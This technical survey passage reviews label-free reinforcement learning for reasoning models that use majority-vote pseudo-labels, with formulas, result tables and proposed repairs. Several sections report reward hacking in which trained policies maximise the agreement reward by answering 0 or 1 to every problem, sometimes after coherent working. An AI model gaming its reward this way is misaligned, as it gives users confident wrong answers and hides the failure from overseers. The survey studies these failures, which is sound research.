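The majority reward does not depend on how decisively an answer won. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises it for reducing dozens of rollouts to one consensus answer, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that it can amplify noise when consensus is weak. GRPO makes this worse. In the group of ten above, the winning answer had only two votes, and each rollout that gave it got +2. With eight votes, each would have got +0.5.

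An earlier method gives weak votes less influence. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, build pairs of better and worse responses. For each problem, the model samples k responses, and each response's vote V is the number that share its answer. The chosen response y⁺ has the most common answer and the rejected response y⁻ has the least common. The method discards the pair if V(y⁺) is below a threshold, and otherwise gives it the weight:

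w = (V(y⁺) − V(y⁻)) / k

With the answers 12, 12, 15 and 9, the chosen response would be one of the 12s, and the rejected one could be the correct 15. Training on this pair would still favor the wrong answer, but with a weight of only 0.25. A problem with seven votes for one answer and one for another would get a weight of 0.75.

The loss combines Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from pairs, with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response:

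loss = −w · log σ(β · log[M(y⁺)/M_t(y⁺)] − β · log[M(y⁻)/M_t(y⁻)]) − (αw/|y⁺|) · log M(y⁺)

Here M is the probability under the model in training, M_t is the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the round, and α and β are hyperparameters. The first term makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, which can happen even if only y⁻ becomes less likely. The second term therefore raises the probability of y⁺ directly.

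Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B for two rounds, with eight responses per problem. The model also wrote new problems, and the researchers kept only those on which enough of the model's answers agreed. The table shows the model's accuracy when it always chooses the most probable next token.

| How pairs were chosen | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Scores from a separate reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
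| Votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| True answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| True answers where available, votes elsewhere | 66.6% | 20.5% |

Training on votes came within a point of training on true answers on both benchmarks, though the researchers still used labelled development problems to set the threshold and decide when to stop training. They also trained on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with no public solutions, where accuracy rose from 11.6% to 18.1%. They had no run with true labels to compare this with.

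The weighting raised accuracy after one round on GSM8K from 58.5% to 61.0%. Raising the vote threshold made the pairs more reliable but left fewer of them. On MATH, requiring a tenth of the votes left 6,700 pairs and gave 15.4% accuracy after one round, requiring half left 1,800 and gave 17.4%, and requiring 70% left 700 and gave 14.8%.

### Agreement within a chain

Methods that count final answers cannot tell a steady derivation from a confused one that ends at the same number. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, compare how strongly each stage of a chain supports its own answer and the answers of other chains. Their method, CoVo (short for consistency and volatility), splits a chain into T states, where state s_i contains the problem and the first i steps. The distance from a state to an answer y is:

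d(s_i, y) = −(1/|y|) · log π(y | s_i)

A small distance means the policy would readily give that answer at that point. Consistency is the share of states that are closest to the chain's own answer. Volatility is the position i of the last state that is closer to a rival answer, divided by T. The table shows two hypothetical chains of five states each.

| Chain's final answer | Closest answer at states 0 to 4 | Consistency | Volatility |
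|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12, 12, 15, 15, 15 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 9, 15, 12, 15, 12 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

CoVo gives every chain with the same final answer the same reward. The simple version averages consistency minus volatility over those chains. The main version turns each chain into a vector and takes the length of their average:

r = (1/G) · ‖Σ_i Con_i · (cos Vol_i, sin Vol_i)‖

G is the number of chains with that answer. Because the reward is an average, having more chains doesn't raise it, and a correct answer can score higher than a more common wrong one. If both chains ending at 12 had the values in the table, they would get 0.4 each, while the single chain ending at 15 would get 0.6.

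For a single chain, the vector's length equals the chain's consistency, so volatility has no effect. With several chains, volatility lowers the reward only if it differs between them. The formula therefore doesn't penalise chains that all waver until the end, whereas the simple version does.

The full reward adds a curiosity bonus for improbable steps, to keep the policy exploring. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. But a policy that strongly favours a wrong answer from the first step could also score well.

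Zhang and colleagues trained three models on a separate set of problems without answers. They compared CoVo with the majority reward and with several algorithms trained on true answers. REINFORCE++ is the fairest comparison because CoVo uses the same algorithm. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.0% | 63.6% | 76.4% |
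| True answers (REINFORCE++) | 51.6% | 67.6% | 78.2% |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 51.0% | 67.8% | 78.2% |
| CoVo | 51.2% | 68.2% | 78.4% |

The three trained versions of each model score within three problems of one another on a 500-problem test. This supports the claim that training can work without labels, but gives little evidence that examining the reasoning chain improves on a plain vote. The curiosity bonus also made little difference here, since Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.0% without it.

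### Regenerating the end of a chain

Another way to test a reasoning chain is to cut off its ending, have the model write a new one and check whether the answer stays the same. The answer should change more often if it was a guess than if the chain derived it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, use this test on multiple-choice questions about images, where a model can easily pick the right option for bad reasons. Their method keeps the first part of a chain, adds slight random noise to the image and generates several new endings. If N endings give |A| different answers, the consistency reward is:

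r_con = c · (N − |A|) / N

In Self-Consistency Sampling, the coefficient c sets the strength of the agreement reward. Four endings that all choose option B earn 0.75c, and four that each choose a different option earn nothing. This reward does not depend on whether B is correct, so a chain that always leads to the same wrong option gets the maximum reward. Training therefore adds it to the usual reward for matching the true answer, which means the method still needs labels.

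The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that scored 54.9% before training. The RLOO algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts.

| Algorithm | True-answer reward | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 57.8% | 65.5% |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| GRPO | 63.6% | 64.5% |

The gain was largest with the algorithm that had done worst on its own, and under a point with GRPO. People also checked 100 correctly answered questions from each benchmark and found faulty reasoning in an average of 25.0 before training and 21.2 after training with the method. Because this comparison starts from the untrained model, it does not show how much of the drop came from the consistency reward and how much from the rest of the training.

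Iwase and colleagues apply the same idea to voting at inference, with no training. To measure what they call prefix consistency, they keep the first 75% of a chain and generate one new ending. In the strongest weighting they tested, an answer gets a vote of 1 if both the original and new endings reach it, and 1/8 if only one does. A new ending can introduce an answer that none of the original chains reached.

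Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. For gpt-oss-120b on a set of olympiad-level science problems, the rates were 66.0% for correct answers and 22.3% for wrong ones. The gap was smallest for a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same problems, at 45.0% versus 37.5%.

These rates determine how far the method can rescue a minority answer. If there are two possible answers, and correct and wrong ones return with probabilities r_C and r_W, a large weighted vote selects the correct answer when the chance that a single chain is right exceeds:

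r_W / (r_C + r_W)

A plain vote needs a chance of success above 50%. With gpt-oss-120b's rates on the science problems, the threshold would be about 25%, so a problem with a 40% chance of success would move from reliably wrong to reliably right. With the Nemotron model's rates, it would be about 45%. Both thresholds are only illustrative, because the measured rates are averages over problems that often had more than two answers.

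Across the 20 combinations, the weighted vote typically matched plain voting's best accuracy with 4.6 times fewer tokens. Iwase and colleagues did not use the signal as a reward or compare it with training on true labels. A policy trained on the signal might learn to state its answer early, and nearly every new ending would then repeat that answer whether or not it was right.

### Agreeing solutions as context

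A majority reward gives one number to a response that may run to thousands of tokens. Gkountouras and colleagues get more out of the vote by also using a solution that reached the winning answer. Their method, CANON, is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information:

1. The model samples 32 solutions to a problem, and a program finds the majority answer.
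2. Among the solutions that reach it, the program picks the one with the highest average token log-probability.
3. A frozen copy of the model reads the problem and this solution, then assigns probabilities to every possible next token at each point in all 32 solutions.
4. The model being trained sees only the problem and learns to match those probabilities.

The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over tokens and then over solutions. The method uses no reward or advantage. Every token provides a training signal, even in a solution with a minority answer, so the model can learn, for example, where the solution departs from the agreed line of reasoning.

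The main comparison trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 83 problems of AMC 2023. The other two benchmarks were not part of training.

| Method | True labels | GPU-hours | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0 | 66.0% | 32.5% | 43.9% |
| Self-Consistency Preference Optimization | No | 1.0 | 66.4% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| TTRL | No | 8.1 | 70.3% | 36.7% | 45.0% |
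| CANON | No | 1.2 | 76.5% | 39.5% | 48.9% |
| GRPO, 60 steps | Yes | 6.4 | 71.7% | 38.4% | 45.4% |
| GRPO, 180 steps | Yes | 19.2 | 79.6% | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| CANON with verified solutions | Yes | 1.2 | 76.9% | 40.4% | 49.9% |

CANON nearly matched the version that used verified solutions. GRPO with true labels eventually scored higher on AMC, but the 3.1-point difference is not statistically significant. The preference method had little chance to work because the 83 problems yielded only 12 usable pairs.

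The table also qualifies the earlier finding that TTRL is nearly as good as training on true labels. TTRL was close to GRPO after 60 steps, but then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. Majority labels may therefore substitute well for true labels in short runs but less well in long ones.

An ablation suggests that most of CANON's benefit comes from the reasoning in the agreed solution. AMC accuracy was 69.5% when the frozen copy saw only the majority answer, 69.9% when it saw a solution to a different problem, and 67.4% with ordinary fine-tuning on the agreed solution. CANON also improved 34 of 35 results in separate training runs on each of five benchmarks with seven models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

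Verified solutions kept a clear advantage over agreed ones on GPQA. After training on GPQA questions, the model scored 62.5% with verified solutions and 54.6% with agreed ones. The untrained model's vote was wrong on 38% of those questions, so the frozen copy was often given a solution that led to a wrong answer.

Gkountouras and colleagues grouped 1,493 results on individual problems, from three models, by the state of the vote before training.

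| Majority answer | Share of the vote | Problems | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Under half | 239 | +21.5 |
| Correct | Half or more | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong | Under half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong | Half or more | 41 | −3.0 |

The most common answer was right 96% of the time when it had at least half the votes, and 41% of the time when it had fewer. A developer can measure its share of the votes without labels, but that doesn't distinguish the 41 wrong answers with at least half the votes from the 875 right ones.

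## Whether agreement still tracks correctness after training

Those votes came from models that had not yet been trained with agreement as the reward. Under that reward, a model can raise its score by solving more problems or by giving the same wrong answer more often, and it earns the same reward either way. Published experiments have found both outcomes, and which one occurs seems to depend largely on the model and the number of problems it trains on.

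### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

A vote can be wrong because the policy's most common answer is wrong, or because a small sample misses the most common answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* calls the first error population-majority bias and the second finite-rollout variation, and gives a formula that separates them.

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and each of m rollouts is right with probability ρ, where m is odd. Let B be 1 if the policy's most common answer is wrong (ρ below ½) and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a vote over m rollouts misses the most common answer. The chance that the vote is wrong is then:

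U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

U equals V if the most common answer is right and 1 − V if it is wrong. When it is wrong, the vote can only be right if the sample misses the most common answer. In the earlier majority-of-three example, V is 0.352 whether ρ is 0.6 or 0.4.

V has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows:

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

The limit is loose for small samples but useful for larger ones. If ρ is 0.6, the limit for three rollouts is 94%, when the true error rate is 35.2%, but a vote over 65 rollouts is wrong at most 27% of the time, and a vote over 257 at most 0.6%. If ρ is 0.4, the same two votes are wrong at least 73% and 99.4% of the time. More rollouts reduce only the errors that come from sampling, so over a whole set of problems, the vote's error rate moves closer to the share of problems on which the policy's most common answer is wrong.

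The formula assumes two possible answers and a policy that stays fixed during voting. With more than two possible answers, the threshold is no longer ½. During training, ρ changes after every update.

### Giving unreliable votes less influence

Since a vote alone can't reveal a consistent mistake, the same researchers aim only at sampling error. Their method, Prompt-Conditional Distributionally Robust DPO (PC-Dr.DPO), builds pairs from a rollout with the winning answer and a rollout with a different one, then trains on them with a variant of the DPO loss. Let κ be the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer, and ν the probability that the loss currently assigns to the pair's intended order. Within each problem, a pair's weight is proportional to:

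ν^(1/(2κ))

When few rollouts agree, more weight goes to pairs that the policy already ranks in the intended order. These pairs have a higher ν, and the DPO gradient is proportional to 1 − ν, so they change the policy less. Suppose two pairs have ν of 0.8 and 0.5. If 90% of rollouts agree, their weights are 0.56 and 0.44. If only 25% agree, the weights are 0.72 and 0.28, and the weighted average of 1 − ν is about 14% lower.

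The reference policy is the policy from the previous step, so at the start of each step ν is 0.5 for every pair and all weights are equal. The weighting has an effect only after updates within the step have made ν differ between pairs.

PC-Dr.DPO also picks the winning answer by how much the last update raised the probability of the rollouts that gave it, instead of by counting votes. It stores a problem's solutions when all rollouts first agree, and trains on those solutions if a later vote picks a different answer.

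The researchers tested five models on six benchmarks, training on each benchmark's own problems without labels. They reported accuracy after a fixed number of steps rather than peak accuracy. PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three other methods, including TTRL, in 24 of 30 settings. It beat all three in 18 of these, tied the strongest in four, and collapsed along with all three in the other two.

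PC-Dr.DPO showed its clearest benefit on the 1,351 mathematics problems of MMLU-Pro, where it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 45.3%, while TTRL lowered it to 10.9%. On the other benchmarks, the two methods usually differed by a few points or less.

In an ablation with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, fixing the exponent instead of letting it depend on the vote lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The fixed exponent was ½, the lowest value the adaptive version can take, so a higher fixed exponent might have done as well as the adaptive one.

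Both settings in which everything collapsed were on AIME 2025, where the models started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout, but agreement among the rollouts still rose towards 100% as accuracy fell to zero. This is the first kind of error, which PC-Dr.DPO does not address.

### How training sharpens the policy

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain how repeated votes increase agreement. Let p be the policy's total probability of giving the majority answer. They start from the usual KL-penalised objective, where β is the penalty's coefficient. For a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for anything else, the optimal probability is:

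p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.72. The table shows a majority answer that starts at 0.40 and a rival that starts at 0.30.

| Round | Majority answer | Rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right but falls from 30% to 3% if the rival is right. He et al. call this process sharpening.

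In this calculation, the latest policy becomes the new reference after each round. With a reference frozen at the start and β = 1, the optimum would stay at 0.64. But developers who use a KL penalty usually set β far below 1. He and colleagues tested β = 0.005, which multiplies the odds by e²⁰⁰, so the optimum is practically 1 even with a frozen reference. That fits their finding that the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

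Real updates move only part of the way to the optimum. If one update covers a tenth of the distance, p rises from 0.40 to 0.424 instead of 0.64. He et al. prove that p still converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and every update covers at least some fixed share of the distance. The final policy gives only the original majority answer, and the responses that lead to it keep their original relative probabilities.

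One experiment trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its probability rose at each of the first ten steps. On one problem, the probability rose from 12.7% to 39.4% after ten steps and to 99.8% after 50.

When a model trains on many problems at once, however, an update from one problem can change the majority answer to another. If the majority answers never changed, training could not raise accuracy above that of the initial vote. TTRL does raise it above that level, even when He and colleagues take the initial vote over 1,024 answers. The assumption that majority answers stay the same therefore fails in the cases where TTRL works best.

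### Early gains followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same majority reward as TTRL, using 32 rollouts per problem and 16 problems per step. They used three separate training sets and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which the model trained on.

Training with the majority reward on 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from past AIME competitions reached the same peak accuracy as training with true labels, about double the untrained model's accuracy. With the 17,398 harder problems of the DAPO dataset, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with true labels, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes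 through the data.

When the model collapsed on DAPO, the majority reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model then wrote what looked like random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping early, using a small labelled validation set to find when performance peaks. This would preserve the gains but require some of the labels that the method was meant to avoid.

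He et al. found the same rise and fall in accuracy with five label-free rewards: the majority vote and four measures of the policy's confidence in its own response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the DAPO problems. Training on the majority vote at first matched or beat training on true labels, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly every combination of settings they tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

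The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, led the model to pad its responses with repetition. The majority reward and a measure called self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

In these runs, training on the majority reward collapsed sooner with more rollouts. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for the whole pass through the data with four or eight. PC-Dr.DPO, however, found that more rollouts made training steadier on the 83 problems of AMC. The two results are compatible. A larger sample identifies the policy's most common answer more reliably, so the updates push more consistently towards it. This helps while that answer is usually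 right but does harm once it isn't.

### One answer to every question

In the worst collapses, the policy replaces its original majority answers with a single answer that it gives to every problem. Sharpening alone doesn't explain this. If every problem kept its original majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the accuracy of the initial vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of single answers.

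A policy that ignores the question can earn the maximum majority reward because, as Shafayat and colleagues point out, this reward encourages consistent answers whether or not they are correct. The collapse on DAPO began early. With 16 problems per step, the policy had trained on at most 9,600 of the 17,398 problems when its accuracy peaked, so it had probably not repeated any. If so, repeated votes on the same problem can't have caused the decline.

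In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the majority reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it answered 0 to every question.

One published response correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. Another derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and also ends with 0. Both received the full reward because all the other rollouts also answered 0. The reasoning was still coherent, unlike the garbled text in Shafayat and colleagues' runs, so a person who read only the working might not notice anything wrong.

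GRPO offers no way back from this state, because a group of rollouts with equal rewards produces no update.

Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues helps separate the effect of wrong labels from that of labels that change with the policy. They replaced some of the true answers to 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, then kept the labels fixed. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse once half were wrong.

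A policy that answers 0 to everything earns the maximum reward under majority voting but almost nothing with fixed labels. This contrast suggests that labels that change during training are a large part of the problem, though the two experiments used different numbers of training problems and were not designed as a comparison.

The majority reward also worked for fewer models than the early TTRL results might suggest. Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,024 problems that each model could solve sometimes but not always. In mathematics and science, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, improved and stayed stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics as its reward rose.

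### Why small sets of problems are safer

TTRL usually trains on a few dozen to a few hundred test problems, and He and colleagues found that the number of problems strongly affects whether training collapses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random samples of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so runs on smaller samples repeated each problem far more often. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The pattern held across three random seeds for 32, 128 and 512 problems.

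When the policy trained on 32 problems, its sampled answers soon agreed on nearly all of them, but its accuracy held up. Its KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057, about half that with 512 problems. He and colleagues suggest that the policy learns separate answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. A policy that trains on thousands of problems can't easily memorise an answer to each, so giving the same answer to all of them may be an easier way to raise the reward.

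They also compared training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with training on the full DAPO set. Training on AMC raised accuracy on AMC and on AIME 2024, which the model had not trained on, and accuracy did not collapse. With training on DAPO, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual.

The thresholds of 128 and 512 apply to one model and one source of problems. In the PC-Dr.DPO experiments, TTRL runs of roughly 600 steps raised the accuracy of all five models on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. MATH-500 is easier than DAPO, so the initial votes were probably right more often.

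Training on a small set of problems does not protect accuracy on those problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and for two models every method had collapsed on it by the end of training. If nearly all the majority answers are wrong, sharpening takes accuracy on those problems to zero. The stability that He and colleagues report is therefore best read as protecting the model's abilities on other problems.

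### Gains from wrong majorities

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500. The reward was the average log-probability of the response's tokens, so these runs are only indirect evidence about voting. After each pass, they checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token.

The model's default answer changed from wrong to right in two of the 25 runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already had. The two improvements came on problems where the response with the highest reward was usually correct, even though the default answer was initially wrong.

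But training on a wrong answer to one problem can improve answers to others. In a further test, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model then correctly answered two other problems that it had first got wrong. However, the same two had also gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs, so the model may already have been close to solving them, which would make them an easy test of transfer.

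A broader test used 32 DAPO problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong but had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was correct. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose, by a few points at most.

He and colleagues interpret this as general sharpening. Putting more probability on the most likely answer helps on any problem where that answer is already right, whatever the policy learned from the training problems. Better formatting is another possible cause. They cite earlier work that attributes the first gains from such rewards to learning the correct output format, which a wrong pseudo-label can teach as well as a right one. Neither explanation requires the policy to learn new mathematics.

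### Which models last longest

He and colleagues also measure when collapse happens. They train a model on the majority reward and record the "Model Collapse Step", the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of majority rewards that match the rewards the true answers would have given. The table compares the Model Collapse Step with the gain on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with true labels. The last column gives a common alternative predictor of that gain, which is the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts minus the accuracy of a single attempt.

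| Model | Collapse step | Gain with true labels (points) | Alternative predictor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

Models that collapsed later gained more from training on true labels, apart from one tie, and the alternative predictor ranked the models less accurately. With settings that speed up collapse, measuring when all seven models collapsed took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them on true labels. Seven models from three families are a small sample, though, and five of them are Qwen models.

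He et al. describe the measurement as needing no true labels, but reward accuracy can't be computed without them. A developer without labels would need to watch for another sign, such as a sudden jump in the majority reward.

A model's earlier training also affects how long its reward stays accurate. Reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size that had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

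Rahman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They first trained models with true labels on eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum training reward in 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. At those points, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by only 10.8 points and Qwen's by 29.7. They used OpenAI's o3 to judge whether the working in each response supported its final answer. Llama's correct answers had supporting reasoning much less often than Qwen's, which suggests that Llama was memorising answers.

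They then tested a remedy on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, before any reinforcement learning. Some copies trained on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning traces, and others on the same problems with only the final solutions. Some copies also had extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. After reinforcement learning with the majority reward, only the copies trained on reasoning traces had improved substantially, and those that also had the extra pretraining improved most. The standard Instruct model did not improve.

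This is good evidence that a model's preparation affects whether it can learn from its own votes, but weaker evidence that supporting reasoning is the cause, because the traces also taught the model to write much longer responses. The researchers kept only traces that ended in a correct answer, so the full method still depended on true labels at an earlier stage.

### Asking the policy to check its answer

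Self-verification replaces the vote with the policy's own judgement of each answer. He et al. tried it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 (3 × 5 + 9). Finding the expression takes search, but checking it takes only arithmetic. A policy that repeats one expression for every puzzle should therefore fail the check, even though it would win every vote.

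He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. For each puzzle, the policy wrote an expression, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the expression used each number once and reached the target. This verdict was the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of puzzles the policy solved kept rising. Both models finished well ahead of versions trained on a confidence reward. The experiment did not include a majority reward.

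Success depended on how well the model followed the checking instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, starting above 60% accuracy and ending above 80%. Countdown is also unusually favourable to this method, because an answer can be checked with a line of arithmetic, and most mathematics problems take much more work to check.

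## Repairs to majority-vote rewards

In the runs that collapsed, the vote determined both the answer and whether it was rewarded. Most repairs still use the vote to propose an answer, but use something else to limit or confirm the reward. The subtitle of *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), "Votes Propose, Proofs Dispose", describes the strictest version.

The repairs differ in how much new information they add. Some only use the policy's votes more cautiously, which can reduce sampling errors and slow sharpening but can't reveal a mistake that many samples share. Others query the policy in a second way, or check its answers with code or a formal proof.

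### Withholding rewards from weak majorities

Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning (SCRL), the method in *What If Consensus Lies?*, rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. It labels an answer as wrong if it has under 12.5% of the votes and the policy was at least as uncertain as average when writing the rollouts that reached it. The measure of uncertainty is next-token entropy. If p is an answer's share of the vote, H the average entropy of its rollouts and H̄ the average for the group, the reward is:

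r = p · 1[positive label] + (p − 0.125) · 1[negative label] − 0.1 · (H − H̄)

The entropy condition is meant to protect rare correct answers. On AIME 2024, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B had an average entropy of 0.208 in correct responses and 0.288 in wrong ones. On MATH-500, the averages were closer, at 0.245 and 0.272.

In the earlier group of ten rollouts, where a wrong answer won with only two votes, SCRL gives no positive label. If we ignore the entropy term and SCRL labels as wrong four of the eight answers that appear once, those four rollouts get an advantage of −1.22 and the other six get +0.82. The popular wrong answer still gains, because GRPO only compares rollouts with one another, but it gains no more per rollout than any other unlabelled answer. But with the answers 12, 12, 15 and 9, 12 has half the votes and a lead of 25 percentage points, so SCRL rewards it just as plain voting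 does.

The table gives accuracy after training on each benchmark with 32 votes per problem.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% | 66.9% | 31.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% | 68.2% | 29.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 16.8% | 65.7% | 85.7% | 14.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL | 26.9% | 66.9% | 85.6% | 41.6% | 25.4% |

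SCRL raised the larger model's average by 7.7 points, but 5.4 of those came from Minerva, where accuracy under TTRL peaked at 14.5% and then fell sharply. The smaller model did worse on Minerva with SCRL. Many Minerva answers are physical quantities that can be written in several equivalent forms, which splits the votes for the correct answer and leaves SCRL with no answer to reward.

Abstaining isn't enough by itself. Without negative labels, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2% on AIME 2025, below its score of 1.9% before training.

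### Spreading the reward over all the answers

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) computes the GRPO loss once for each distinct answer, as if that answer were correct, instead of choosing a single label. It then adds up the losses, giving more weight to answers with a larger share of the vote.

Suppose that of 16 rollouts, eight end at 12, which is wrong, four end at 15 and four end at 9. If an answer's weight depends on its vote share through a bell curve that peaks at a unanimous vote and has a width of 0.5, then 12 gets a weight of 0.48 and the other two answers get 0.26 each. Each rollout ending at 12 has a net advantage of +0.18, and each of the others has −0.18. Plain majority voting would give +1 and −1. The weighted update still favours 12, but much less strongly.

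RESTRAIN adds two other limits. If the most common answer has fewer than three of the 16 votes, every rollout gets an advantage of −1, which pushes the policy away from all of them. Each problem also has a fixed weight based on how much the original model's answers agreed, so the policy can't raise the weight by becoming more confident.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems. The mathematics column averages four benchmarks.

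| Reward | Mathematics | MMLU-STEM | GPQA | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.3% | 58.3% | 32.2% | 38.0% |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 40.0% | 59.4% | 33.6% | 42.2% |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1% | 80.9% | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| True answers | 49.0% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 51.4% |

TTRL collapsed after about 50 steps in this experiment, while RESTRAIN kept improving. RESTRAIN's overall score nearly matched that of training on true answers, but only because it led on the science questions. In mathematics, the subject of the training problems, it was 2.9 points behind. With an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, the overall averages were 30.6% for TTRL, 35.8% for RESTRAIN and 39.6% for training on true answers.

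The weighting over answers mattered most. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with the majority answer and kept the other two limits, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%. The average was 42.1% without the penalty for low agreement and 47.7% without the problem weights. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they set the penalty to 2 instead of 1, or applied it below five votes instead of three. A developer would need some labelled problems to find good values for these two settings.

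All three parts of RESTRAIN favour agreement, so none can correct a confident wrong majority. The fixed problem weights give the largest updates to the problems on which the original model's answers agreed most, whether or not those answers were correct.

### Keeping the reward off the answer tokens

In a diagnostic run, *Don't Peek at the Answer* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority reward. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Over the last 50 steps, the policy had collapsed to answering 1 to nearly every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them.

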